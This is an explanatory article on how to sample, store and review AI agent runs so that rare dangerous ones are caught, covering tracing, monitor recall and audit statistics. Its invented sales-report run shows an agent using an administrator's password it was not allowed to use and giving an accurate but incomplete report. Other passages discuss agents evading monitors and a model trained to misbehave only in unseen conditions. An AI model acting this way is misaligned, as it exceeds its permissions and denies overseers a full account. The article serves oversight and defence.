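# Choosing which AI agent runs to check when the dangerous ones are rare

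## What is an agent trajectory, and why is only part of the record read?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model reads a task, chooses an action such as opening a file or running a command, gets the result back and chooses again, until it judges the task done. Companies use agents to write software, analyse data and deal with customers, and this use is growing fast. *TrajectoryDB* (Zheng and Yang, 2027) cites figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many models. The amount of text agents consumed there grew about fourteenfold between February and August 2026, to nearly five times what people consumed directly.

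Most of this work is harmless, but occasionally an agent deletes data it should have left alone, uses an account without permission, or misleads the person it works for. Operators want to find those cases, but they have far more records than anyone can read closely, so they must choose which ones to keep and read. Software engineers and auditors were working on versions of this problem long before AI agents existed.

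### One run, step by step

A trajectory, or run, is an agent's whole attempt at one task, including its reasoning, tool calls and their results, in order. A step is one action in the run and the reasoning before it. In one invented run, an office worker writes to an agent: "The nightly sales report hasn't arrived since Tuesday. Please get it going again."

| Step | Agent's reasoning | Tool call and result | The same step as a default software record |
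|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The job's log should show why it stopped. | Reads the log. Result: the sales database refused the login because the password had expired. | execute_tool read_file, 0.04 seconds, no error |
| 2 | The job needs a working password. The settings folder may hold one. | Searches the folder for "password". Result: the expired one, and one that belongs to the database administrator. | execute_tool search_files, 0.3 seconds, no error |
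| 3 | The administrator's password will work, and the user wants the report today. | Starts the report with the administrator's password. Result: report sent to 14 people. | execute_tool run_command, 9 seconds, no error |

The agent then tells the worker that the login had expired and that the report is running again. Both statements are true. But nobody had given the agent permission to use the administrator's password, and only the two middle columns show that it did.

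The right-hand column comes from software tracing, which engineers use to find out why a program is slow or broken. *Traces*, a guide from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets conventions for trace records, defines a trace as the path of one request through an application. A span is one unit of work on that path, with a name, a start time and an end time. The guide's example has a root span and two child spans. All three have the same trace identifier, and each child also has its parent's identifier, so a program can rebuild the tree.

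An agent run fits this scheme quite well. Honeycomb, which sells tracing software, lists the usual span names as invoke_agent for the agent's whole work, chat for a model call, and execute_tool for a tool call. The sales-report run would produce eight spans: the root, three tool calls, and four model calls (one for each step and one for the closing message).

The fit is looser in two respects, the first of which is time. The root span in the OpenTelemetry example lasts about half a millisecond. On the AI service that Zheng and Yang operate, requests in the same piece of work can come hours or days apart, and the longest sessions last weeks, so there is no natural point at which a recorder can mark such a run as finished.

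The other is what counts as trouble. A span's status is "unset" by default, which in OpenTelemetry means that the operation completed without an error, and all eight spans of the sales-report run would have that status. Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* that a correct final answer can hide unsafe tool use. A sequence of actions can also be unsafe even though each one looks acceptable, which OpenAI observed in its long-running agents, according to Zheng and Yang. Searching a settings folder and starting a report are both ordinary actions, and a reader can see the harm only by reading the steps together.

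### Three points at which runs drop out of view

Some runs leave no usable record. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which are still in development, advise recording software not to capture instructions, inputs, outputs, or the arguments and results of tool calls unless the developer opts in. This is sensible because the text is often large, it may contain personal information, and storing it may be expensive or restricted by privacy rules. But a company that keeps the default settings gets only the right-hand column of the table, plus details such as the model's name and the number of tokens (the pieces of text, about four characters each, that models read and write). For busy live systems, the conventions recommend putting the text in separate storage with its own access controls and leaving a reference to it on the span.

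Even a developer who opts in will lose some text. A Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) post on running agents in production recommends that agents never wait for the tracing system. If the trace store is unreachable, the agent keeps running and the operator loses the records. The post also recommends stripping sensitive data from tool results before logging them. This is good practice, but in the sales-report run the sensitive data is the administrator's password, and a crude filter could remove both the password and the text showing whose it was.

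Other runs do leave a record, but part of it is later deleted. Retention limits are one cause, and the way agents handle long tasks is another. Each request to the model normally contains the whole history so far. When that history grows too long, the agent's software replaces early messages with a summary or shortens long tool results. Zheng and Yang found such changes in 80 percent of the sessions on their service. An operator who keeps only the last request of each session will therefore often have only a summary of the early steps, and that summary may well leave out the step that mattered.

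The remaining runs are stored in full, but no person or machine reads them. A monitor is a fixed program, an AI model or a person that reads a run and judges whether something is wrong. The CNCF post describes a team whose agents complete hundreds of sessions a day, already too many to review by hand, so people there look only at sessions that an automatic check has flagged.

These losses have different remedies. Adding readers doesn't help if a run left no text. But if the record is complete and just hasn't been read, someone can still go back to it months later when a complaint or a strange bill gives them a reason to.

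### What storing and reading cost

Storage is cheap for all but the largest operators. The runs in Phan and colleagues' two sets averaged about 83,000 and 36,000 characters. If a typical run is 80,000 characters, or roughly 20,000 tokens, it takes up 80 kilobytes at the four bytes per token that Zheng and Yang assume. A million such runs take up 80 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Logging every request in full takes much more space, because each request repeats the history before it. For runs of 50 equal steps, it would take about 25 times as much, or 2 terabytes for the million. At an assumed price of 3 cents per gigabyte per month, storing that would still cost only $60 a month. Repetitive text also compresses well, and Zheng and Yang shrank their own data twentyfold with a standard compression program.

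Storage costs much more at the largest scale. Zheng and Yang estimate that a hypothetical one-gigawatt data centre with a million fully used chips would produce about 35 petabytes of such text a day. At the same assumed price, keeping one day's output for a month would cost about $1 million, or about $50,000 if the twentyfold compression held. But an ordinary company that discards its records probably does so for privacy, or because nobody changed the default, and not to save on storage.

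Reading costs more than storing, and the price depends heavily on the reader. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model that an operator might use as a cheap monitor, costs 10 cents per million tokens read and 50 cents per million written, according to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* page. OpenAI's small model GPT-6 Luna costs the same, according to Willison (2026) in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest public model, costs $8 and $40, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. That is 80 times as much as either small model. Human reading has no list price, so the last row of the table below is an estimate. It is based on 20,000 tokens, or about 15,000 words, which take an hour to read at 250 words a minute, and an assumed cost of $50 for that hour. The two models in the table each write 2,000 tokens of analysis per run.

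| Reader | One run of 20,000 tokens | A million such runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.3 cents | $3,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 24 cents | $240,000 |
| A person | $50 | $50 million |

These estimates are rough and could be too high or too low. Willison measured that a long prompt takes about a quarter more tokens in Haiku 5.5 than in its predecessor, so the four-characters rule may underestimate Haiku's cost. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists a half-price rate for work that can wait, which usually includes offline monitoring, where records are checked after the agent has acted. The length of the run affects the cost more than either of these. Haiku's rates rise fivefold for prompts above 100,000 tokens, so a run of 400,000 tokens would cost about 20 cents to read with Haiku and $3.28 with Fable.

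Measured costs fall in the same range. Phan and colleagues had AI models examine 73 runs, at prices from June 2026. The cheapest method trimmed each run to at most 50,000 characters and made one call to a small model, which cost 11 cents for the whole set, or 0.15 cents a run. The most expensive made several calls per run and cost $2.46, or 3.4 cents a run. All 73 runs were known failures, and the models had to find where each went wrong. The prices therefore carry over to safety monitoring better than the accuracy would. The team also used its trimmed method on an agent inside Huawei that completes hundreds of runs a day, and could afford to check all of them.

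In an example from Anthropic, a one-hour coding session uses 65,000 tokens and costs about 70 cents. Having Fable 5.2 read that much text would cost about 60 cents, nearly doubling the bill, while Haiku would add about 1 percent. An operator can therefore usually afford to have a cheap model read everything, though these prices don't show how much that model would miss. Close reading, by a strong model or by a person, remains scarce. The amount of it available in a given period, measured in runs, money or hours, is the review budget.

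### Catching and counting

We need three more terms to describe how well a monitor does. If 10 out of 1,000 runs are dangerous, a monitor might flag 8 of them, along with 50 harmless runs. The base rate, the share of all runs that contain the behaviour sought, is then 1 percent. The monitor's recall, the share of dangerous runs that it flags, is 80 percent. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless runs that it flags, is 50 out of 990, or about 5 percent. Recall and the false-positive rate have different denominators, which matters a good deal when dangerous runs are rare. In this example, false alarms already outnumber real finds by about six to one, and there would still be about 50 of them if only one run in the thousand were dangerous.

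People read a sample of runs for two purposes, and the best sample for one is often a poor sample for the other. The first is to catch individual dangerous runs, so that somebody can stop the agent, undo the damage or warn whoever was affected. The second is to estimate how common dangerous runs are, which a company needs to know when it decides whether an agent is fit for release or whether a fix has worked.

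Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 runs involved a password, and that these include 8 of the 10 dangerous runs. A reviewer who has time to read 100 runs and wants to catch dangerous ones should read those 100, and will find 8. This result alone can't show how common dangerous runs are, because 8 percent of the runs read were dangerous, compared with 1 percent of all runs, and the reviewer has no information about the 900 skipped.

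A reviewer who picks 100 runs at random will find only one dangerous run on average. The resulting estimate is still right on average, though rather noisy, because every run had the same known inclusion probability. This is the chance, set by the selection rule, that a given run is picked. In the password sample, that chance was 1 for some runs and 0 for all the others, and no later calculation can make up for the runs that could not be picked.

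### A standing example

Real agent traffic is larger than this and hopefully much safer. Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000,000 runs a month, 20 of those runs are dangerous, and the review budget covers a close reading of 10,000. All three figures are invented. The base rate is then 1 in 50,000, and the company can read 1 run in 100. If the runs are of the typical length above, reading 10,000 of them would cost about $2,400 with Fable 5.2 or take people 10,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 60 people for a month.

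Assume for now that the company records and keeps every run in full, and that a close reader always recognises a dangerous one. Even under these generous assumptions, the company does not know that twenty of its million runs are dangerous. It knows only about the dangerous runs that turn up in the 10,000 records it chooses to read.

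## How many runs must be checked before finding nothing means anything?

Suppose the company picks its 10,000 runs at random, so it has a 99 percent chance of skipping any particular run. The chance of skipping all 20 dangerous runs is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent, so it has only an 18 percent chance of reading at least one. In about four months out of five, the company will read 10,000 harmless runs and may well conclude that its agents are safe.

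The same reasoning works for any sampling rate f and any number k of dangerous runs. The chance that the sample includes at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)^k

Solving for k gives the number of dangerous runs that must occur before a random sample is likely to include at least one. At a sampling rate of 1 percent, there must be 299 dangerous runs for a 95 percent chance of including one. At 0.2 percent, there must be about 1,500, and even a 50 percent chance requires about 350. Developers do use rates this low. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, states that one monitor read 0.2 percent of some less common internal traffic, in addition to anything another monitor had flagged.

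Checking a fixed percentage of runs is a poor rule, though. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, make this point about elections, where some states require officials to audit a set share of precincts, such as 1 percent. If one run in a thousand is dangerous, reading 1 percent of 10,000 runs will turn up a dangerous one about 10 percent of the time, while reading 1 percent of a million almost always will. At a given base rate, the chance of finding a dangerous run depends on how many runs the company reads and hardly at all on the total. Aslam and colleagues compare this to looking for a black grain in well-mixed sand, where a handful is enough whether it comes from a cup or a beach.

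### The rule of three

The company doesn't know k, so it has to reason in the other direction, from a clean sample to the base rates that could have produced it. If a share p of all runs is dangerous, one random run is harmless with probability 1 − p, and n random runs are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. This gets smaller as p grows. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean sample would have only a 5 percent chance:

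(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 10,000 clean runs the bound is 3 in 10,000, or 300 dangerous runs in the month's million. The true number in the example is 20, so the bound is correct but not very informative. The company should expect a clean sample if there are 20 dangerous runs, and it would still get one about 13 percent of the time if there were 200.

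Doctors have used the rule of three since the 1980s. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series included a major blood-vessel injury that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb, but the upper bound on that risk ranged from 0.4 to 12 percent, depending on the size of the series. Some AI researchers now report zeros this way too. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026), a paper on programs that model an environment, calls a count of zero "a censored zero" and gives its upper bound. For 0 cases in 2,000, that bound is 0.19 percent, slightly higher than the rule of three's 0.15 percent because the paper uses a stricter interval.

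The 95 percent describes how the method performs over many samples. It is not the probability that the base rate is below the bound, which also depends on what the company had reason to believe beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends stating those prior beliefs openly, and warns that a bound chosen out of caution can backfire in later calculations. For example, *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism compounds when bounds are added together. Suppose the company has ten kinds of agent with 100,000 runs each, and it reads 1,000 runs of each kind and finds none dangerous. The rule allows up to 300 dangerous runs per kind, so the ten bounds add up to 3,000. But it is practically impossible for 3,000 dangerous runs to escape all ten samples. Pooling the 10,000 readings gives a bound of 300 for all ten kinds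 together.

### From one in four to one in a million

A small sample is usually enough to find a common problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that the people responsible for AI-written research should have to explain it to independent auditors without help from AI. The paper calculates that if 25 percent of projects would fail, auditing 17 at random each quarter gives a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure.

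The first three rows of the table are theirs. The last two apply the same formula to rarer failures.

| Share of cases that would fail | Checks for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 1 in 10 | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 1 in 20 | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 693,000 | about 2.3 million | about 4.6 million |

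Once failures are rare, finding one that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many checks. Seventeen audits would find a one-in-a-thousand failure less than 2 percent of the time. Bodkin and colleagues want to detect a general loss of understanding, which would affect a large share of projects, so missing rare failures isn't really a flaw in their proposal. They say that auditors need cues about where to look when failure rates are lower.

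Testing before release has the same problem when the behaviour is very rare. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that a one-in-a-billion failure could still happen many times if a billion people run agents continuously. Ruling out a higher rate than that would take about 3 billion clean runs, and just reading them with Claude Haiku 5.5, at 0.3 cents a run, would cost $9 million. The paper instead proposes changing the model's weights to make failures more common, then correcting the count for the change. The estimate can become unstable if the altered model rarely produces some of the failures the original would. The method also needs a model that testers can change and run again, so it can't replace reading the records of work that agents have already done.

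### When the monitor misses things

The figures so far assume a reader who recognises every dangerous run. If the monitor has recall r, the chance that a random run is both dangerous and flagged is p × r, and the upper bound rises from 3/n to:

3 / (n × r)

With a recall of 80 percent, finding nothing in 10,000 checked runs is consistent with up to 375 dangerous runs in the million, instead of 300. The company's chance of catching at least one of its 20 dangerous runs falls from 18 to 15 percent.

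Choosing which recall to use is harder. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged 96 percent of staged conversations in which an agent pursued a hidden side task, but only 72 percent of synthetic pieces of reasoning about high-stakes actions. The company's bound would be about 313 with the first figure and 417 with the second. Recall can be far lower against an agent that knows how to avoid the monitor.

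Uncertainty about a monitor's recall means more runs must be checked, even if the average estimate is right. Vets face this problem when they check a herd for disease using a test that misses some infected animals. Green, in *A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing*, includes the uncertainty in the calculation and expects it to raise the required sample in most cases. Suppose a monitor's recall is equally likely to be 60 or 100 percent. The average is 80 percent, but a 95 percent chance of detecting a dangerous run takes about 10 percent more runs than if recall were known to be 80 percent.

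Why a monitor misses dangerous runs matters more than how many it misses. If it misses one in five more or less at random, reading more runs makes up for it, but that won't help if the monitor does not recognise a certain kind of harm at all. Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann discuss the same problem in nuclear inspections in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*. An instrument may fail to notice that some material is missing from a container, and when such errors are systematic, a bigger sample can't raise the chance of detection above the instrument's own. So if there is a 10 percent chance that a monitor cannot recognise a dangerous behaviour, the company can never be more than 90 percent sure of detecting it, even if the monitor reads every run.

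Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1 percent of ordinary internal traffic. At that rate, a sample of 10,000 harmless runs would produce about 100 false alarms, and someone would have to investigate all of them before the company could call the sample clean. Mistakenly dismissing a dangerous run would lower the recall of the whole process. Green's method lets vets accept a certain number of positive results before they declare a herd infected. Such an allowance would be useless here, because the 10,000 runs contain only 0.2 dangerous ones on average, too few to stand out among 100 false alarms.

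### The auditors' and inspectors' formula

The rule of three assumes an unlimited supply of runs. A month's records are finite, so checking a large share of them leaves fewer unchecked runs that could be dangerous. Financial auditors account for this with discovery sampling, which they use mainly to look for fraud. GAO's *Statistical Sampling*, a guide from the audit agency of the US Congress, describes how an auditor chooses an intolerable error rate and the desired chance of finding at least one error at that rate, then looks up the sample size in a table. In the guide's example, there are 500 items and the intolerable rate is 1 percent, or 5 errors. The auditor needs a sample of 225 for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error, while the rule of three would give 300.

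Nuclear inspectors use a formula instead of a table. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, gives it in its manual on safeguards, the inspections that check whether anyone has diverted nuclear material. With N items in total, d of them defective, and an accepted chance b of missing all d, the sample size is:

n = N × (1 − b^(1/d))

This follows from the formula at the start of the section. The sampling rate is n/N, so the chance of missing all d defects is about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting that equal to b and solving for n gives the sample size. In the manual's example, a plant holds 12,000 items, each containing 20 kilograms of uranium, and the inspectors want a 95 percent chance of detecting the loss of 1,500 kilograms, or 75 items' worth. The formula gives a sample of 470 items.

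For the company, N is 1,000,000, d is 20 and b is 0.05. The twentieth root of 0.05 is 0.861, so the company must read about 139,000 runs, almost 14 times its review budget, to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one dangerous run. With Claude Fable 5.2, that would cost about $33,000 a month. If the company keeps reading 10,000 runs a month, and the number of dangerous runs stays at 20 a month, it will take about 15 months to reach the same 95 percent chance.

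The formula is approximate, but *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that the exact sample size is at most three items smaller in all cases relevant to safeguards. The formula also works when inspectors apply it separately to several storage areas, however a thief spreads the theft among them. In one of the IAEA's examples, inspectors have a 30 percent chance of missing the theft in each of two areas and a higher chance in the others, but only a 4 percent chance of missing it everywhere.

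The choice of d matters much more than the approximation. Nuclear inspectors derive it from the amount of material that would be worrying. Aslam and colleagues derive it from the margin of victory. Suppose the winner of an election led by 1 percent across 400 precincts of equal size, and nobody would risk altering more than a fifth of the votes in any one precinct. A cheat would then have needed at least 10 precincts to change the result. A company with AI agents has no comparable figure to work from, so it has to decide how many dangerous runs it would be willing to overlook. The number of runs it must read depends heavily on that decision. If it set d at 200 instead of 20, reading about 15,000 runs would be enough.

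Finding one dangerous run does not show that the rate of dangerous runs is high. According to the table in GAO's guide, a sample of 225 from 500 items has a 45 percent chance of including an error even if there is only one among the 500. The guide is therefore wrong to state that an auditor who finds one error knows the error rate is at least the intolerable rate. Aslam and colleagues correctly treat the test as one-sided. A clean sample lets the auditor reject a high rate with some confidence, while a find is a reason to investigate further.

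### Sampling steps or whole runs

The company could also randomly sample steps instead of whole runs, and this choice can matter as much as the sampling rate. Suppose a run has 2,000 steps, 150 of which are harmful. A company that reads 0.2 percent of all runs has a 0.2 percent chance of reading this one. If it reads 0.2 percent of all steps instead, it will read about four steps of this run, with a 1 − 0.998^150, or about 26 percent, chance of reading at least one harmful step.

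Both methods require the same amount of reading on average. Sampling runs gives a small chance of seeing all 150 harmful steps, while sampling steps gives a much better chance of seeing one or two. The advantage of sampling steps therefore depends on the harm continuing for many steps. If only one of the 2,000 steps is harmful, either method has a 0.2 percent chance of including it.

But a step can be hard to judge alone, as in the sales-report run. A compromise is to sample steps and read each one with everything that came before it. Anthropic did something close to this with its most common agent software. It sampled 25 percent of the model's replies that contained tool calls, and its monitor read each one with the full prompt, which normally includes the history so far. In a run with 10 such replies, the chance of sampling at least one is 94 percent.

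This has two drawbacks. The monitor rereads the early steps, so for a run of 50 steps of equal length it would read about six times as much text as if it read the finished run once. It also tends to miss the end of the run, because on average three steps follow the last sampled one. A second Anthropic monitor read every reply from this software without the prompt, so those last steps got some scrutiny, but without context.

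Sampling by step also changes what a clean sample means. If a monitor reads all 10,000 steps of 200 runs and finds nothing, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03 percent of steps but 1.5 percent of runs. Developers' published rates need the same care. Anthropic reports that the model was dishonest about reckless actions or tried to make them harder to notice in less than 0.0002 percent of replies, or 1 in 500,000. If runs had 50 replies each and every case came from a different run, that would be up to 1 run in 10,000. Most of the theory assumes whole runs. For example, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bounds the chance of failures that testers have not yet seen, but it assumes that they observe each run in full and leaves partly observed runs to future work.

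### Does a model that misbehaves once do it again?

Sampling would be much more powerful if dangerous behaviour tended to repeat, and Anthropic's risk update argues that it would. According to the update, if Mythos Preview ever attempted something seriously harmful, it would probably do so several times, because it would decide more or less independently at each good opportunity. Even at the attack rate that maximises the chance of exactly one attack, it would more often than not attack either never or at least twice.

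A footnote gives the calculation, but its formula has a misprint. If there are n opportunities to attack and the chance of attacking at each is p, the chance of exactly one attack is n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1). This is greatest when p is 1/n, where it equals (1 − 1/n)^(n−1). The footnote gives that expression as the chance of *not* attacking exactly once, which should be 1 − (1 − 1/n)^(n−1). The corrected formula gives 56 percent for three opportunities and approaches 63 percent as n grows, which agrees with the footnote's figures, while the printed one gives 44 percent and approaches 37 percent.

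The misprint is harmless, but the calculation doesn't support the claim. The 63 percent includes both models that attack once and models that attack repeatedly. With many opportunities, the model never attacks in 37 percent of cases, attacks once in 37 percent and attacks at least twice in 26 percent. Only 42 percent of the cases with any attack include a second one, so at this rate a model that attacks will more likely than not do so only once. If the model would attack 0.1 times on average, a second attack follows in only about 5 percent of the cases with a first. Repetition becomes more likely than not when the average is above about 1.3, and at an average of 3 it happens in 84 percent of the cases with a first attack.

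A better version of the argument would treat the rate as unknown. Suppose the average number of attacks is equally likely to be 0.1 or 10. An attack is then strong evidence for the higher figure, since a model with the lower average would probably not have attacked at all. Given at least one attack, the chance of another is about 92 percent. How convincing this is depends on how plausible high rates were before the attack was seen.

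Repetition also helps detection much more when monitors already read most of the traffic. If a monitor reads everything and catches 80 percent of attacks, a second attack raises the chance of catching at least one from 80 to 96 percent, provided the monitor's misses are independent. For a company that reads 1 percent of its runs, a second attack raises the chance from 1 to 2 percent. The argument therefore applies much better to Anthropic's most common agent software, which its monitors covered closely, than to the traffic it sampled at 0.2 percent. Anthropic also makes an exception for attacks meant to discourage later ones by changing the model's weights or prompts, and it claims significant protection only against harm it can recover from.

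### Bursts and single disasters

Dangerous runs may well come in bursts, because one faulty update or strange document can affect many runs at once. If the company selects each run separately with a 1 percent chance, it has an 18 percent chance of reading at least one of 20 dangerous runs, even if all 20 happen on the same afternoon. But if it draws 1 percent of its customers and reads all their runs, the chance is only 1 percent when all 20 come from one customer.

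The International Standards for Phytosanitary Measures' *Methodologies for sampling of consignments*, which guides checks on plants in trade, has a separate method for pests that cluster in parts of a shipment. The table in Bodkin and colleagues assumes that failures are independent, which can greatly overstate the chance of finding one if they cluster. Suppose that a quarter of teams fail every audit and the others never do. If the auditors choose four teams at random and do all 17 audits on them, their chance of finding a failure is 68 percent, compared with 99 percent if failures were independent.

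Bursts also make a clean month limited evidence about the next one, because the bound applies only to the runs from which the company drew its sample. New tools or new kinds of task can bring out new behaviour. Anthropic trained a test model to misbehave only in circumstances that did not arise in the company's internal use at the time. A sample of that use, however large, would have contained no sign of the problem.

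Random sampling is weakest when a single run could do unacceptable damage. The inspectors' formula then has d = 1, and a 95 percent chance of including that run requires reading 950,000 of the million runs. To be 95 percent sure of finding all 20 dangerous runs, a company would have to read about 99.7 percent of all runs. With offline monitoring, even a company that reads every run may find a dangerous one too late to prevent the harm.

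## Should the choice be made when a run starts or after it ends?

The calculations so far assume that the company stores every run and reads only a sample. Large software systems usually sample earlier, storing only some of the requests they handle. The choice then matters more, because the company can't go back to a run it never stored. In head sampling, the system chooses whether to store a request as soon as the request starts. In tail sampling, it chooses after seeing how the request went. In retroactive sampling, it holds everything briefly and collects a record only after something has gone wrong.

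### Deciding at the start

In head sampling, the tracing software gives each request an identifier when it reaches the first component of a system and sets a flag, usually at random, that determines whether the other components record it (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, *The Benefit of Hindsight*, 2022). Each component passes the identifier and the flag to the next and writes its own spans only if the flag is on. A central store then joins the spans that share an identifier. Because a single draw covers every component, the store receives either the whole trace or nothing. If ten components each made their own 10 percent draw, only one request in 10 billion would produce a complete trace.

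The classic example is Dapper, Google's internal tracing system. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) reports that one web search could involve thousands of machines, and that recording every search increased the average search time by 16.3 percent. Recording 1 in 16 cut the slowdown to about 2 percent, and at 1 in 1,024 it was too small to measure. The first production version recorded 1 request in 1,024 on average.

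Dapper sampled traces a second time to limit storage. It converted each trace's identifier into a number between 0 and 1 and kept the trace only if the number was below a threshold. All spans in a trace share an identifier, so this step also kept or dropped whole traces. Google could change the total volume by editing one setting.

Such low rates work for common faults because the same fault occurs many times in a busy service. Suppose a fault affects one request in a thousand. A service that handles 10,000 requests a second will have 864,000 faulty requests a day, and at Dapper's rate it will record about 840 of them. A fault of the same frequency would affect 1,000 of the company's million runs a month, and the company would record about one of those. If only 20 runs were dangerous, it would have a 2 percent chance of recording any of them.

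Google had the same problem with its quieter services, and began replacing the fixed sampling rate with a target number of traces per unit of time. Sigelman and colleagues note that under this scheme, a service with dozens of requests a second can record all of them. The company's agents start one run every 2.6 seconds, which is very little traffic by Google's standards.

The original reason for sampling so little is also much weaker for agents. A web search has to finish in a fraction of a second, but an agent may wait several seconds for each reply from its model, so nobody will notice the time it takes to write a record. *Sampling Strategies*, a guide from the monitoring software company Sentry, recommends recording 100 percent of agent runs and notes that the model calls cost far more than the records. Sentry earns more when customers record more, but the storage prices given earlier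 support its advice.

The guide also warns that an agent often starts work inside an ordinary web request, and every model and tool call then inherits the tracing software's decision about whether to record that request. Sentry's example code records 20 percent of ordinary requests and all requests to web addresses that the developer has listed as leading to agents. If the developer leaves an address off the list, 80 percent of the agent runs that start there will leave no trace. Sentry suggests counting tokens and errors on every call, whether or not the trace is kept. These counts can't explain what an agent did, but they could reveal that most of its runs are missing from the store.

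### Deciding after the end

Tail sampling has to hold spans somewhere until a request has finished. In OpenTelemetry this is the Collector, a program that receives spans and passes them on to storage. Every component sends all its spans to the Collector, which groups them by trace identifier, holds them in memory for a time, and then applies the operator's rules. A rule can test for an error status, a long duration, a certain number of spans or particular text, or it can pick traces at random. The Collector keeps a trace if at least one "keep" rule matches it and no "drop" rule does. It discards all other traces.

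OpenTelemetry's example policy keeps every trace that contains an error and a random 25 percent of the rest. Suppose the company applies this policy to its million runs, and 20,000 of them contain an error, such as a failed command. It would store those 20,000 and about 245,000 others. The table shows how many of the 20 dangerous runs it would store on average under this policy, and how many if it cut the random part to 1 percent to save space.

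| Random share of error-free runs | Runs stored | Dangerous runs stored if 4 of the 20 had errors | Dangerous runs stored if none had errors | Head sampling with the same storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 265,000 | 8 | 5 | 5.3 |
| 1% | 29,800 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

With the smaller random share, the policy stores seven times as many dangerous runs as head sampling if a fifth of the dangerous runs contain errors. But if dangerous runs resemble the sales-report run, in which every step succeeded, the policy stores fewer of them than random selection would, because two-thirds of its storage goes to harmless failures. The benefit of waiting until a run ends therefore depends on which signs the rules look for.

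Ordinary software has this problem too. *Gleaner* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trace with normal timing and a success status. Conventional samplers would discard it, even though one of its log messages records a critical configuration failure. The team's sampler also uses log messages and takes 0.74 milliseconds per trace. When it kept 1 percent of traces, automatic tools found the causes of faults with 42 to 107 percent higher accuracy than with the next-best sampler. But the team injected those faults deliberately, and the sampler's score counts errors, warnings and delays, so the result is weak evidence about harm that produces none of these.

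Waiting also takes memory. By default, the Collector currently waits 30 seconds and holds up to 50,000 traces (pkg.go.dev, *Tail Sampling Processor*, 2026). Once it reaches that limit, each new trace replaces the oldest, so above about 1,670 new traces a second, the Collector drops traces before it has applied the rules to them. If each trace were an agent run of 80 kilobytes, the full buffer would take up 4 gigabytes, or about 100 gigabytes if every model request contained the whole history.

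One Collector must also receive all the spans of a trace, or it will apply the rules to only part of the trace. Large systems use two layers for this, and the first sends all spans that share an identifier to the same Collector in the second. Costs can also be hard to predict. OpenTelemetry warns that a rule that keeps slow traces can suddenly keep a great many when the network is congested.

For agents, the most serious weakness is the 30-second wait. The timer starts when the first span arrives, so the Collector would decide whether to keep a two-hour run based on roughly its first 30 seconds, when the agent may only have read its instructions and opened a file. It applies the same decision to later spans for as long as the trace's entry stays in the buffer. On a busy website, that might be less than a minute, but the company's million runs a month would take 36 hours to fill the buffer.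 If the Collector dropped a run early, it would therefore also drop everything the agent did over the next day and a half, including any steps that failed with obvious errors.

Once an entry has left the buffer, the Collector treats any further spans as a new trace, waits another 30 seconds and evaluates them without the earlier spans. Optional caches can store decisions for longer, but they are off by default.

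A company can fix much of this by raising the wait to 24 hours and setting the Collector to decide sooner if the root span arrives. Tracing software normally sends a span when the work it covers finishes, so the arrival of an agent run's root span is a fairly good sign that the run is over. The Collector would hold at most about 33,000 of the company's runs at any time, or 2.7 gigabytes at 80 kilobytes each.

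Waiting runs are still at risk if the Collector shuts down, because it either judges them on partial data or drops them, depending on another setting. An operator can also set a maximum trace size, above which the Collector drops a trace immediately. This limit is off by default and should probably stay off for agents, because it removes the longest runs, which have had the most opportunities to go wrong.

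### Collecting only after a trigger

With tail sampling, components send every span over the network, and the Collector then discards most of them. Zhang and colleagues built a system called Hindsight to avoid this waste. They point out that nearly all the overhead comes from sending and processing records, and very little from writing them to a machine's own memory.

In Hindsight, each machine writes its spans to a reserved block of memory and overwrites the oldest traces as the block fills up. It also records the addresses of neighbouring machines that handled the same request, called breadcrumbs. When a program detects a symptom, such as an error or an unusually slow reply, it fires a trigger containing the trace's identifier. A coordinator then follows the breadcrumbs from machine to machine, and each machine sends its part of the trace to the central store. The researchers compare this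 to a dashboard camera that saves the last hour of footage after a sudden jolt.

In one experiment from a 2023 conference paper, Zhang and colleagues used 93 services modelled on those of Alibaba, a Chinese e-commerce and cloud company. They chose 1 percent of requests at random as the rare cases that each method had to catch.

| Method | Rare cases stored whole | Highest network traffic | Loss of peak capacity |
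|---|---|---|---|
| Head sampling at 1% | about 1% | 1.4 MB per second | almost none |
| Tail sampling | about 100% at 1,000 requests per second, 71% at 2,000, 28% at 3,000 | 78 MB per second | 14% |
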